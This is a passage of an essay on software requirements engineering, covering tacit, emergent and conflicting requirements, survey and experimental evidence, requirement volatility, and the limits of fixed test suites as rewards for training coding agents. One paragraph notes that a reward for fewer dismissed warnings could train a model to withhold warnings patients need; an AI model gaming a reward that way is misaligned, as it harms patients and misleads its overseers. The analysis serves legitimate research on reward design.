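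Finally, there are requirements that nobody knows yet. A swimmer wanted a device that would show his strokes per lap. He only decided that it should detect a change of direction after the analyst asked how it would determine the length of a lap. A test suite written before that conversation couldn't have included this requirement.

In every case except the swimmer's, the information existed before anyone wrote a test, so the tests could have reflected it if the right people had talked to each other.

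### How often practitioners report missing requirements

The largest body of evidence is NaPiRE, a family of surveys whose name stands for "Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering". Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, report on the 2014/15 round, which 228 companies in 10 countries completed. One person answered for each company (or for each business unit of a large one). The respondents saw a list of 21 problems, picked the five most critical in their experience, and said which of those they considered a major cause of project failure. These are the ten that they picked most often:

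| Problem | Companies that picked it | Of these, blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 (33%) |
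| Communication flaws within the team | 62 (27%) | 25 (40%) |
| Stakeholders who can't separate requirements from known solutions | 56 (25%) | 10 (18%) |
| Insufficient support by the customer | 45 (20%) | 24 (53%) |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 15 (34%) |
| Weak access to customer needs or business information | 42 (18%) | 16 (38%) |

Incomplete or hidden requirements rank first, but companies that picked this problem were less likely to blame it for a failure than companies that picked moving targets or poor support from the customer. Unclear or unmeasurable non-functional requirements were also among the 21 problems listed but didn't make the top ten, so these respondents seem to have worried more about missing requirements than about unmeasurable ones.

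Méndez Fernández and colleagues divided the companies by size and by way of working, and between 41% and 64% of each group picked the problem. Of the 30 small agile companies, 18 picked it, even though agile methods use short cycles and frequent customer feedback, which are supposed to help. Respondents most often attributed the problem to weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people who handled requirements. The effects they named most often were late projects, rework after implementation and poor quality.

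These figures measure opinions. The respondents chose from a list researchers had drawn up from earlier studies. Almost a third of the companies were Brazilian, and Méndez Fernández and colleagues say they can't tell how representative the sample is. The "incomplete or hidden" category is also broad, since it includes requirements that nobody mentioned as well as those that an analyst heard and forgot. The answers are more than ten years old, from a time when people wrote nearly all code by hand.

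The ranking looks fairly stable. An earlier round with 58 respondents in Germany had put the same problem first. Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements*, analysed the 2014/15 answers from Austria and Brazil separately and found the problem among the most critical in both countries. Nine of the 14 Austrian companies picked it, and five ranked it first. Méndez Fernández and colleagues planned another round for 2017, with more open questions and fewer ready-made answers.

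For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies. Ten of the practitioners (42%) had worked with stakeholders who struggled to understand or express their own needs and priorities. One described stakeholders who took some features for granted and never mentioned them, so requirements were missing at the end.

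Only two of the 24 interviewees said end users had taken part directly, while 15 said customers had. One explained that the system was meant for the whole population of Sweden. In most of these projects, anything only the users knew had to reach the developers through somebody else. This suggests that developers fail to ask the right person at least as often as they fail to get a clear answer, though 24 interviews are too few to be sure.

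Palomares and colleagues also heard about a migration in which the new system was supposed to do what the old one did. Nobody knew how the old system worked, and the customer found out what should change only when tests of the new system went wrong. A reference program helped a lot in the port of Bun, but such a program is less useful when nobody can say which parts of its behaviour people want to keep.

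### What analysts hear but do not write down

What customers leave unsaid is only part of the problem. In *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) analysed 14 quasi-experiments (experiments without full random assignment) with 134 participants. Most were master's students in Madrid, and 21 were researchers and practitioners at a conference. Between them, 110 participants held 124 interviews, and the other 24 listened to a recording.

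In a typical session, a participant had 30 minutes to interview someone playing the client and then 90 minutes to write down everything they had learned. One client wanted software for a battery recycling plant, a field the participants did not know. The other wanted a messaging app, which all of them understood. Aranda and colleagues listed about 50 elements (concepts, processes and requirements) for each case and counted how many appeared in each report.

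Interviewers mostly reported the most central things. Of 88 people who interviewed the recycling client, 85 mentioned batteries and 81 mentioned the step in which a machine separates them. Only 24 reported that somebody enters a delivery note when batteries arrive, and only one reported the collection note for the vats of waste that leave the plant. A verifier built from these reports would probably check the sorting machine thoroughly but barely check the paperwork.

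An element could be missing from a report because the client never mentioned it or because the analyst didn't write it down. To separate these causes, Aranda and colleagues gave the last 24 participants a recording of under seven minutes that described everything on the list. They had 20 minutes to listen and could stop and rewind. They wrote a report and then answered a questionnaire about the case.

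| How participants got and gave the information | Messaging app | Battery recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, then written report | 35% | 42% |
| Recording, then written report | 35% | 56% |
| Recording, then questionnaire | 71% | 67% |

The recording stated every element, but the written reports still omitted 65% of them for the messaging app and 44% for the recycling plant. When asked, the writers could supply many of the missing elements. Part of the loss therefore happens in the writing, and a team can recover some of it with little effort, for example by having a colleague question the analyst soon after the interview or by keeping a transcript.

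How much questioning recovers is uncertain, partly because only ten people heard the messaging recording and 14 the recycling one. A questionnaire also gives cues, so people may recognise items they would never have recalled. And anyone who uses messaging apps can answer some questions about them without having listened, which may be why the gain was 36 percentage points for messaging and only 11 for recycling. The 11 points are probably the better guide. Even with the questionnaire, about 30% of what participants had heard was still missing.

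Experience made no clear difference to which elements people reported. NaPiRE respondents, by contrast, blamed inexperience more than almost anything else. The experiments are better evidence than opinions about causes, but only 19 participants had five or more years of experience with requirements, so the experiments could easily have missed a benefit that takes a decade to develop. The choice of questions may matter more. Aranda and colleagues cite an experiment by Pitts and Browne with 54 practising analysts, in which specific prompts brought out more requirements than general questions did.

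### Confusion as a clue

Analysts can't ask about something they don't suspect, but they can notice when they are confused. Ferrari and colleagues argue that ambiguity, which is harmful in a written specification, is useful in an interview because it often shows where something has been left unsaid.

One customer wanted to know how long he would have to wait for a bus and where the bus was. The analyst couldn't see why anybody who knew the waiting time would need the position. The customer wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, so that he could take other transport if the streets were jammed. A developer who only added a map would have met the stated requirement but might have left out the traffic.

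This kind of confusion arises when a statement doesn't fit what the analyst already believes about the goals, the other requirements, the field or how the system might work. It also arises when the analyst can't make sense of the statement, or finds two equally plausible meanings in it. In each case, the analyst has a reason to ask for clarification.

A misunderstanding is dangerous when the analyst settles on a wrong meaning that seems plausible. A mother wanted an automatic baby swing whose movement could change, because novelty relaxed her daughter. The analyst assumed she meant a change of speed and didn't ask. He realised his mistake only when she later mentioned choosing a sequence of movements in different directions. If she hadn't brought it up, the wrong requirement would have gone into the specification, and a test would have enforced it.

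Ferrari and colleagues identified 232 ambiguous statements in the 34 interviews and judged what each had helped to reveal. When the customer was a software engineer, 59% of the ambiguities revealed a tacit requirement and 12% a tacit fact about the field. When the customer was an expert in another field, 15% revealed a requirement and 61% a fact about the field. In Zave and Jackson's terms, talking to the engineers mostly improved R, the requirements, while talking to the other experts mostly improved K, the domain knowledge. Between 4% and 9% of the ambiguities revealed nothing new.

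The percentages are only illustrative, and Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a rigorous empirical study. One of them conducted every interview, the team judged its own results, and the 232 statements include only the ambiguities he noticed. He certainly missed some, since Ferrari and Gnesi (2018), in *Interview review*, found that reviewing interviews afterwards revealed a considerable number of previously undetected ambiguities. A review takes some hours of an analyst's time, and so do the interviews, which is one reason *LLMREI* (2025) explores having a language model conduct the interviews.

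Ambiguity helps only if the customer says something related to the missing requirement, because a subject that never comes up can't confuse anyone.

### What fifty surveyors did not mention

Watching people work can reveal things they never mention in conversation. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) surveyed methods in *Requirements Elicitation* and judged that workshops and prototypes have limited potential for finding unknown knowns. They saw more promise in open-ended interview questions and in observation, but noted that observers depend on luck.

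Sporsem and colleagues describe DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships. It was replacing the software that about 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and record problems. Its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, then showed the same group new features in test sessions over video every two or three months. The developers had never had such close contact with users, but they still felt they were guessing and asked to visit a ship.

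The researchers interviewed nine people and spent more than 80 hours with seven surveyors, crawling through storage tanks, climbing crane towers and driving to remote ports. The surveyors had simplified their work when they described it in interviews, but they gave much more detail on board, where they had something to point at. Some of what the researchers learned could become automatic checks.

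| What the surveyors relied on | What a program could check |
|---|---|
| New checklist items marked in red, a feature that disappeared when a new system came in | Add an item and see whether the program marks it |
| Recording a problem in a short, unpredictable break, for which the application needed too many taps | Count the taps, once somebody has chosen a limit |
| Names for parts of a ship that make sense to surveyors | Compare the names with a list that surveyors have approved |
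| Talking through difficult cases by phone | Whether the built-in chat works, but not whether anybody will use it for a difficult case |
| A good relationship with captain and crew, which starts over coffee on the bridge | Nothing |
| A "gut feeling" about where to look first | Nothing |

The gut feeling comes from small signs such as fresh paint, an untidy deck or a tense crew. One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check all the lights certified for explosive environments, and then found many other problems. He said people could learn this only through years of experience. Sporsem and colleagues don't think software should try to replace such judgement. The software should still not get in the way when a surveyor changes plans, but it is hard to see how to write a test for that requirement.

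The function for recording problems worked technically, so it would have passed ordinary tests. But the surveyors avoided it during inspections and used photographs and handwritten notes instead. By their standards, a pass would have been a false accept, and a workshop with 50 of them hadn't prevented this mismatch.

Observation is expensive. It requires researchers' time, travel and protective equipment, and developers who go along are not writing code. Sporsem and colleagues argue that even a week in the field may well pay for itself, but they don't report measuring the savings or any improvement in the product. They also studied only one company, whose users were unusually skilled. The expense comes only once, since a check for the red marking can run thousands of times once written. Still, people who turn GitHub issues into training tasks for about five cents each are unlikely to pay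 for a day of observation on a tanker.

### Does a trained model already know the conventions?

One objection is that much of this applies to human analysts and programmers, who start out ignorant of most fields, whereas a current language model has learned from an enormous amount of code, manuals, regulations and user complaints. People may not need to tell it that passwords must not appear in a log file, or that one patient's record should close before the next one opens.

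The objection is strong for requirements that people leave out as obvious, if they are obvious everywhere. It also applies to some knowledge held by people nobody asked, if they have published it. In one of Ferrari's interviews, the customer and the analyst discussed a smart elevator at length, including its safety, but neither mentioned certification. A model trained on text about elevators would probably have mentioned it.

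The objection is weaker for local facts. Another customer wanted an app to help people sort their rubbish, and mentioned fines for getting it wrong. The analyst knew about recycling and believed there were no such fines. That was true of the places he knew, but in the customer's town the bins stand inside apartment buildings and residents do get fined. General knowledge supplies the usual answer, and people rarely think to mention that their situation is unusual. A model that always has a plausible answer may also be less likely to ask, like the analyst who thought he understood the baby swing.

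A model can learn requirements that are hard to put into words only if people's work leaves a record. Programmers find it difficult to say what makes code readable, but a model can learn from the many examples of readable code without anyone stating the rule. The surveyors' phone calls left no record. DNV had introduced the chat function partly to capture those conversations, but the surveyors used it only for the simple ones.

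A model can't know a requirement that nobody has thought of, but it could make a good guess from similar products. It might well have asked the swimmer about turning round, though he would still have had to decide whether he wanted the feature.

People can also know a convention without acting on it. The participants in the Madrid experiments were familiar with messaging apps, but their reports contained only 35% of the elements. Models may behave differently. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same task twice, once with the convention stated and once without.

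A model also earns no extra reward for following a convention unless a hidden test checks for it. The model's knowledge would be more useful earlier, when somebody is writing the tests. The model could list the conventions that probably apply, and the people on the ward could cross out the ones that don't.

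## Emergent requirements: what people want only after seeing the system

The people on the ward can judge a list of conventions because they already know how they do their work. An emergent requirement, by contrast, doesn't exist until somebody has designed, seen or used the system. The nurses wanted a warning about changed doses only after they had worked with the software for a month, so even a perfect interview before the installation would have missed that requirement.

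### How new requirements arise

Requirements often emerge only after users have seen and commented on a model or prototype, as Nuseibeh explains in *Weaving together requirements and architecture* (2001). Boehm called this "I'll know it when I see it", or IKIWISI. An analyst might show the ward's pharmacist a mock-up that lists allergies alphabetically, and the pharmacist might then ask for the dangerous ones at the top. She may have always preferred that order, in which case the requirement was tacit, or she may have formed the preference on the spot, and she may not know which. Either way, tests written before the mock-up don't cover that requirement.

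Design choices also create requirements. Suppose the developers meet the half-second limit by keeping a copy of each patient's summary on the tablet. The hospital now needs a way to erase a lost tablet, and nurses need to see how old the copy is. Neither need would exist if the tablet fetched every summary from the server. Swartout and Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) that specification and implementation have to be mixed, when others were advising developers to finish the specification before building.

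Nuseibeh's "twin peaks" model turns this into a way of working. Developers work on the requirements and the architecture (the system's main structure) side by side, adding detail to each in turn. An architecture can rule out some requirements, and companies that buy ready-made software choose many of their requirements from what the available packages can do. Nuseibeh drew on experience in industrial projects and gave no measurements. He thought many developers already worked this way without acknowledging it.

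Finally, a system changes the work it supports. Lehman and Ramil, in *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, describe how each new version changes what its users do and what they consider satisfactory. Users who need a function the system lacks often turn to a separate program first, find that moving data between the two causes delays and errors, and then ask the developers to add the function.

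The change can also make the original domain knowledge false. Suppose the allergy warnings work so well that nurses stop checking the paper chart. If nobody has entered a patient's allergies, no warning appears and nobody checks the chart, so the hospital now needs a message that appears when the allergy record is missing. In Zave and Jackson's terms, K included the statement that nurses check the chart, which was true when the analyst wrote it down but stopped being true once nurses relied on the warnings.

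### Lehman's three classes of program

In *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (1980), the software researcher Meir Lehman used this difference to classify programs by their relation to the world.

| Class | What makes the program acceptable | Example | What a fixed verifier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (specification) | It satisfies the specification | Placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another | Check everything that matters, indefinitely |
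| P (problem) | Its approximate solution is good enough in practice | Choosing moves in chess | Check the rules exactly, but the quality of play only by comparison |
| E (embedded) | It suits an activity that it has become part of | Managing a company's stock, or a ward's medication | Check what people wanted when somebody wrote the tests |

The queens and chess examples appear in Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), a summary of Lehman's article. A verifier can confirm a solution to the queens problem by checking all 28 pairs, and that check will never go out of date. If somebody later wants nine queens, Lehman and Ramil would treat this as a new specification and a new program.

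A chess program could in theory find the best move by searching every continuation, but there are far too many, so real programs approximate. A verifier can check that each move is legal and count wins against a fixed opponent. Once the program wins every game, the score can't measure further improvement, although stronger opponents may still beat it.

Lehman and Ramil argue that the word "correct" has no meaning for E-type programs, which support real-world activities. A specification is finite, but such an activity has an unlimited number of features, and some of them change unpredictably. Even if somebody has proved that the program satisfies a formal specification, users judge each run by the state of the world at that moment.

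Lehman also claimed that developers can always divide a P- or E-type system until every module is of type S. The function that calculates a child's dose is such a module, and its tests stay valid until the hospital changes the formula. If Lehman was right, verifiers can use fixed tests to score a lot of the coding in an E-type system, but somebody still has to decide what each module should do and whether the modules together suit the ward. Lehman and Ramil later added that reusable components also have to evolve to keep their users satisfied.

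### Where the changes come from

In 1993, Harker, Eason and Dobson divided changing requirements into five classes by the source of the change. We can illustrate each class with an example from the hospital.

| Class | Source of the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable | The organisation's environment | A new funding rule obliges the ward to record the cost of each drug |
| Emergent | Better understanding during development | The pharmacist wants dangerous allergies at the top |
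| Consequential | Use of the system | Nurses who rely on warnings need to know when allergy data are missing |
| Adaptive | Variation in how people do their tasks | A night nurse who covers two wards needs a combined list |
| Migration | The move from old ways of working to new ones | Paper and screen must agree for the first three months |

*Enduring and volatile requirements* (Sommerville, 2008) replaces the last two classes with "compatibility" requirements, which depend on the organisation's other systems and processes. It contrasts all the volatile classes with enduring requirements, which come from an organisation's core activity. A hospital will always have patients, nurses and treatments, so tests about those should last.

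Harker and colleagues used "emergent" narrowly, for requirements people discover during development. Consequential requirements are also emergent in a broader sense, because they would not exist without the system. A mutable requirement such as the funding rule would have arrived anyway, and the government may announce it months ahead, giving testers time to prepare. Testers cannot get such notice of a consequential requirement, because it arises only after people have used the system.

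### How fast requirements change

Few studies have measured how fast requirements change in industry. *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, 2004) followed one release of a large product at a company it calls Global Development Systems. About 120 developers worked on it in sequential phases. The researchers read staff's change request forms, compared them with other project documents and interviewed managers. They defined volatility as the number of requirements added, deleted or modified in a period, divided by the total number of requirements.

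| Month in 2002 | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility (rounded) | 6.9% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0% |

Over 16 months the staff filed 78 change requests, of which 42 concerned requirements. Nurmuliani and colleagues put the overall volatility at 6%. The peak came in May, when reviewers were finishing their work on the specification, and many requests followed from their comments. The main causes were changes in customer needs or the market, the developers' growing understanding of the product (emergence in Harker's sense), and changes in company policy.

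The fall to zero may mean that the requirements had settled, or that people stopped requesting changes as the deadline approached. The figures end before customers received the release, so they exclude any requirements that arose from using it.

Changes to requirements can take up much of the effort on a software project. One government project ran from April 2009 to August 2010 and delivered 240 requirements. The 282 recorded changes to its requirements took 2,405.5 of the project's 4,222 days of effort, or 57%. Some of this work added functions that the customer valued. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Software Requirements Change Taxonomy* (2011), a summary of research on the project, reports that changes in the customer's organisation or in the vision for the product tended to cost more than changes in the specification or the technical solution. They also tended to be worth more to the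 customer, involve more groups of stakeholders and be harder to control. A team that updates its tests only for changes in the specification may therefore miss some of the most valuable changes.

Customers are not always the main source of requirements changes. At an aerospace manufacturer, engineers examined more than 1,000 changes to 700 requirements and traced over 80% to causes inside the company and about 15% to customers.

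Refusing changes would keep the tests valid, but it might leave customers with a system they no longer want. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) reports that many studies have found that cost, delay and defects rise with the rate of change, but that none of them looked at what happens when a team doesn't make the changes. Few companies seem willing to refuse changes, although many NaPiRE respondents picked moving targets as a critical problem. Palomares and colleagues cite a survey of 377 people in China, in which only 14% kept to the contract when changes came after the customer had signed it, and 80% tried to negotiate.

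### How quickly a test suite goes out of date

If a fraction v of the requirements changes each month, the share that a test suite from the start still matches after t months is

M(t) = (1 − v)^t

Writers on software projects often repeat monthly rates of 1% or 2% without giving the data needed to check them. The table uses 2% as an illustrative low case and the 6% from Nurmuliani and colleagues as a higher one.

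| Months | 2% a month | 6% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 83% |
| 6 | 89% | 69% |
| 12 | 78% | 48% |
| 24 | 62% | 23% |

The formula assumes a constant rate, but the measured rate ranged from zero to almost 17%. Compounding the eight monthly rates gives a 65% match after eight months, close to the 61% from a constant 6% rate. Extending the 6% rate to two years is much riskier, since the measured rate had fallen below 2% by September.

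The formula also assumes that every requirement is equally likely to change, whether or not it has changed before. If a few requirements change repeatedly while the enduring ones don't, as may happen in practice, more of the suite stays valid than the formula predicts. Added requirements also count towards volatility, but they make the suite incomplete without making any existing test wrong.

An all-or-nothing score is much more sensitive to changes in requirements. Suppose a suite covers 50 requirements, each with a 2% chance of changing in a month. The chance that none changes is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so after one month there is about a 64% chance that at least one test is out of date. A program that meets the new requirements could then score 0 while one that meets the old ones scores 1.

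This decay is a problem for a company that keeps using the same suite to judge a product that keeps changing. It matters less for a training task from a public repository, because the issue and the tests come from the same time. A model can still learn from a bug fixed in 2022, even if the project has since dropped the feature. But such a task has no follow-up request. It ends when the tests pass, so the model gets no reward for writing code that the next developer can easily change.

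### Benchmarks that change the specification in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents (models that edit files and run programs on their own) with requests that arrive in stages. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, between three and eight per problem. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and any code it wrote in the previous stage. It doesn't see the tests, the later stages or its earlier conversation.

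In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program can pass the first stage as easily as one that builds a general design, but it must later rewrite much of its code. A verifier for the first stage alone would give both programs the same score.

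Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict and isolated scores, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core score.

| Score | Tests the code must pass for a stage to count as solved | GPT 5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All tests, including those from earlier stages | 14.8% | 9.7% |
| Isolated | All tests for the current stage | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| Core | Tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows | 66.8% | 67.3% |

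No model passed every stage of any problem. The models' average core score fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed, and the cost per stage more than doubled.

The low strict scores have several causes besides poor adaptation to change. A mistake in the second stage counts against all later stages until the agent repairs it. Many hidden tests cover edge cases that the agent has to infer from the specification. Orlanski and colleagues also dropped candidate problems that leading agents could solve in a single attempt. The later stages may also be harder in themselves, which could be tested by letting some agents start them from clean code. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may score considerably higher.

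Other benchmarks take their stages from the history of public repositories. Orlanski and colleagues cite one with 98 milestones, *EvoClaw* (Deng and colleagues, 2026), where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. They object that an agent working on human-built code doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its own early design decisions.

They also measured how the code itself changed. Their measure of "erosion" starts from each function's cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through it:

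mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 Python repositories, where people presumably wrote most of the code.

The evidence that erosion made later stages harder is weaker. When prompted to avoid bloated code, GPT 5.5 reduced its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, or 11 fewer of the 196 stages. Tidier code might help over more than eight stages, but the experiment can't show that.

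These benchmarks test how agents respond to change, but the changes do not emerge from use. Orlanski and colleagues wrote every stage in advance, so an agent gets the same second request whatever it built for the first. A user who had tried the search tool might have asked for something different. A test of emergent requirements needs someone to react to the particular program the agent produced, and a simulated user could do this.

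### Can retraining or live data keep the score current?

A developer might reply that a company can revise its tests, retrain the model and use data from the running system to see what people want. Software teams already do part of this. *Requirements Engineering Practice and Problems in Agile Projects* (Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2017) analysed answers from 92 organisations that use agile methods. A large majority updated their list of planned work when requirements changed after the first release.

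Revision still takes time, because somebody has to notice the change, agree on a criterion with the other stakeholders and write the test before training can start. Suppose this takes a month and the company retrains every three months. If 6% of requirements change each month, the tests used to train the model match 94% of current requirements just after retraining and 78% just before the next round. At 2% a month, the figures are 98% and 92%, which many companies could probably accept. A model could draft the new tests in minutes, but the nurses would still spend a month finding out what they want.

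The team also has to work out which tests a change affects. In the survey, answered in 2014 and 2015, about a fifth of the organisations did not analyse the effects of changes to requirements, and more than a fifth kept no explicit links from requirements to code or design documents. Without such links, a tester may update one check and overlook another that contradicts it. Lehman and Ramil warn that any update to a specification or program comes after a delay and may be incomplete or wrong, and the same applies to updates to tests.

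Live usage data avoid some of this work, because the system can record what people do without anyone writing a criterion. But these records are hard to interpret. If nurses dismiss a warning within a second, they may have understood it at once or stopped reading warnings. A reward for fewer dismissals could train a model to withhold warnings, including some that patients need. Records also cover only functions that already exist, so at DNV they would have missed the surveyors' handwritten notes.

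Live data also fit poorly with a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. A program can run eight versions of a search tool on the same files, but a ward can't repeat a night shift. Trying different versions on different nights would mix the effect of the software with differences in patients and staff, and would expose patients to unapproved versions. The nurses would also change how they work with each version, so what they wanted by the eighth night might partly depend on the versions they had already used.

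## Conflicting requirements: when stakeholders want different things

Up-to-date tests don't help if the ward's doctors and its privacy officer want different things at the same time. Requirements conflict when a system can't meet all of them in some situation that can occur. Some conflicts are obvious. The privacy officer wants clinicians to type a reason whenever they open a record, which breaks the three-second limit every time, so somebody will notice at the first demonstration. Other requirements conflict only in rare situations, and people can agree to all of them without noticing the exception.

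### Boundary conditions

Suppose the hospital adopts two goals:

- G₁: when a clinician asks for a patient's record in an emergency, the system shows it.
- G₂: the system shows a record only to staff authorised for that patient.

The domain knowledge K includes two facts. Only the patient or the records office can authorise a clinician, and doctors in the emergency department have no authorisation in advance. One night, while the records office is closed, an emergency doctor asks for the record of an unconscious patient. Call this situation B. By G₁ the system must show the record, and by G₂ it must not. In symbols,

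K, B, G₁, G₂ ⊢ false

*Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) brought the main kinds of inconsistency between requirements into one framework. It calls goals "divergent" if they are compatible in general but contradict each other under some boundary condition B. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) lists three tests for a boundary condition. First, B and K must together make the goals contradictory. Second, dropping any one of the goals must remove the contradiction, as it does here, since a system with only G₂ can refuse. Third, B can't just be the statement that the goals are not all met, because that would make almost any set of goals divergent.

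Boundary conditions can be hard to foresee. Van Lamsweerde gives the real example of a scientific journal that wanted to keep its reviewers anonymous and pass their reports to authors unaltered. These goals conflict when a reviewer is known as the only French expert on the subject, because typical French mistakes in the report's English reveal who wrote it.

### What a test suite does with a conflict

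| Emergency? | Doctor authorised? | What the goals require |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | G₂ allows the system to show the record |
| No | No | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Show |
| Yes | No | Show (G₁) and refuse (G₂) |

A test suite that covers only the first three rows leaves the fourth to the agent. A program scores 1 whether it opens the record or refuses, so training doesn't favour either behaviour. What the software does for the unconscious patient then depends on the model's earlier training or on chance, and nobody at the hospital has made the decision.

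If a tester adds the fourth row, the test needs an expected result, and either result favors one stakeholder over the other. The privacy officer would say that a test requiring the record to open could reject a correct program, and the emergency doctor would object just as much to the opposite test. If two testers add opposite tests, no program can pass both, so the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks from public repositories rarely have this fault, because the developer's own fix has to pass the tests, which therefore match the developer's choice.

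### How engineers resolve conflicts

Carvalho and colleagues discuss a controller for a pump that removes water from a mine. One goal is to switch the pump off when there is methane, because the pump could cause an explosion. The other is to switch it on when the water is high, because the mine could flood. The boundary condition is high water and methane at the same time. Engineers had earlier proposed two repairs by hand:

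- Run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane. This accepts the risk of a flood.
- Switch the pump off when there is methane and the water is not high. This accepts the risk of an explosion.

The two repairs are equally good as logic, since each adds one condition to one goal. Carvalho and colleagues' program, ACoRe, can generate both. It found resolutions for all 25 specifications tested, and its better search methods came close to three of the eight repairs that people had written by hand. The program searches through small changes to the goals and scores each candidate on whether the goals are consistent, how many known conflicts it removes, and how close it stays to the original in wording and behaviour. None of these scores measures whether a flood is worse than an explosion, so a person who knows the mine still has to choose between the repairs.

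The hospital could weaken G₂ in the same way, so that it applies only outside emergencies. It could also add an exception in which the record opens, the system logs the access, and the privacy officer reviews the log the next morning. Hospitals often call this "breaking the glass". A test can confirm that the record opens and that the log has a new entry, but not that the privacy officer reads the log. The hospital could also prevent B from occurring, for instance by staffing the records office at night.

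Engineers can also rank the goals. In the requirements for San Francisco's BART trains, a safety goal limited how far a train's commanded speed could exceed its actual speed. A comfort goal required the commanded speed to be at least 7 mph above the actual speed, to spare passengers uncomfortable acceleration. A train close to an obstacle can't meet both goals. Van Lamsweerde's solution keeps the safety goal unchanged and suspends the comfort goal in that situation. Most people would agree with that ranking, but they may disagree on how to rank privacy against speed of treatment.

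### Negotiating with WinWin

When no ranking is obvious, the stakeholders can negotiate. Barry Boehm's report *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (2000) describes a method and a series of software tools he developed for this. Each stakeholder enters "win conditions", which are what they want from the project. If everyone agrees to a win condition, it becomes an agreement. If anyone objects, the stakeholders record the conflict as an issue, propose options for resolving it, and revise the options until everyone accepts one. The negotiation reaches "equilibrium" when agreements cover every win condition and no issue remains open.

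Boehm argues that leaving one party out usually hurts the others too. A developer and a customer may both be happy with a quick, cheap and sloppy product. The users lose first, then the developer's reputation suffers and the customer has to pay for the work again. A test suite written by the developer and the customer alone could reward this kind of product.

Most of the evidence comes from student projects at the University of Southern California. *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns* (Egyed and Boehm, 1999) compares two groups of student teams. In 1995, 23 three-person teams negotiated the requirements for a hypothetical library system, and in 1996, 14 six-person teams did so for real digital libraries. *Analysis of system requirements negotiation behavior patterns* describes a role-play of the 1995 kind, in which the three students played a user, a customer and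 a developer and started from suggested goals and options.

The teams with real projects took longer to resolve conflicts and find options. In both years, users and customers contributed most when the teams were collecting goals, and developers contributed more when the teams were identifying conflicts and options. An analyst who interviews only users may therefore hear most of the goals but few of the conflicts. The two sets of teams also differed in size, so we can't attribute every difference to the realism of the task.

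Boehm and Egyed (1998), in *Software requirements negotiation*, found that most of the stakeholders' win conditions, or what they wanted from the project, were not involved in any dispute in the library projects. They also found that features of a team's negotiation predicted the quality of its early project documents, and that WinWin reduced friction.

By 2000, teams at two universities had used the tool in more than 100 negotiations with real clients. Clients at USC gave the projects average ratings between 4.46 and 4.74 out of 5 at the planning stage. In the first three years, 17 USC teams built working software. Sixteen of the applications satisfied their clients, but only seven went into use. Boehm's report has no comparison group that negotiated without WinWin, so it is unclear how much the method contributed. Students who share a grade also have more reason to cooperate than rival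 hospital departments do.

Agreements did not always last. In the first year, the librarians wanted to redo all the negotiations after they saw the prototype. Boehm had earlier used the approach by hand on a $100 million defence research programme. Each monthly meeting ended in agreement, but by the next one the participants had "reinterpreted" what they had agreed, and they took six months to reach a shared vision.

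### Merging stakeholders into one score

Negotiation takes months and training requires a numerical reward, so a developer may prefer to collect everybody's preferences and combine them with a formula. Suppose the hospital is considering three designs for emergency access to patient records. In "Log", the record opens at once and the system logs the access. In "Reason", the doctor types a reason first. In "Colleague", a second clinician has to approve the access.

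| | First choice | Second | Third | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | Log | Reason | Colleague | Wants the least delay |
| Privacy officer | Colleague | Log | Reason | Expects people to type nonsense as a reason |
| Hospital lawyer | Reason | Colleague | Log | Wants a written justification |

If they vote on two designs at a time, Log beats Reason by two votes to one, Reason beats Colleague by two to one, and Colleague beats Log by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. Whichever design the hospital installs, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. If the winner of the first vote then faces the third design, the third design always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. No reward function can reproduce these votes, because it would have to score Log above Reason, Reason above Colleague,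 and Colleague above Log.

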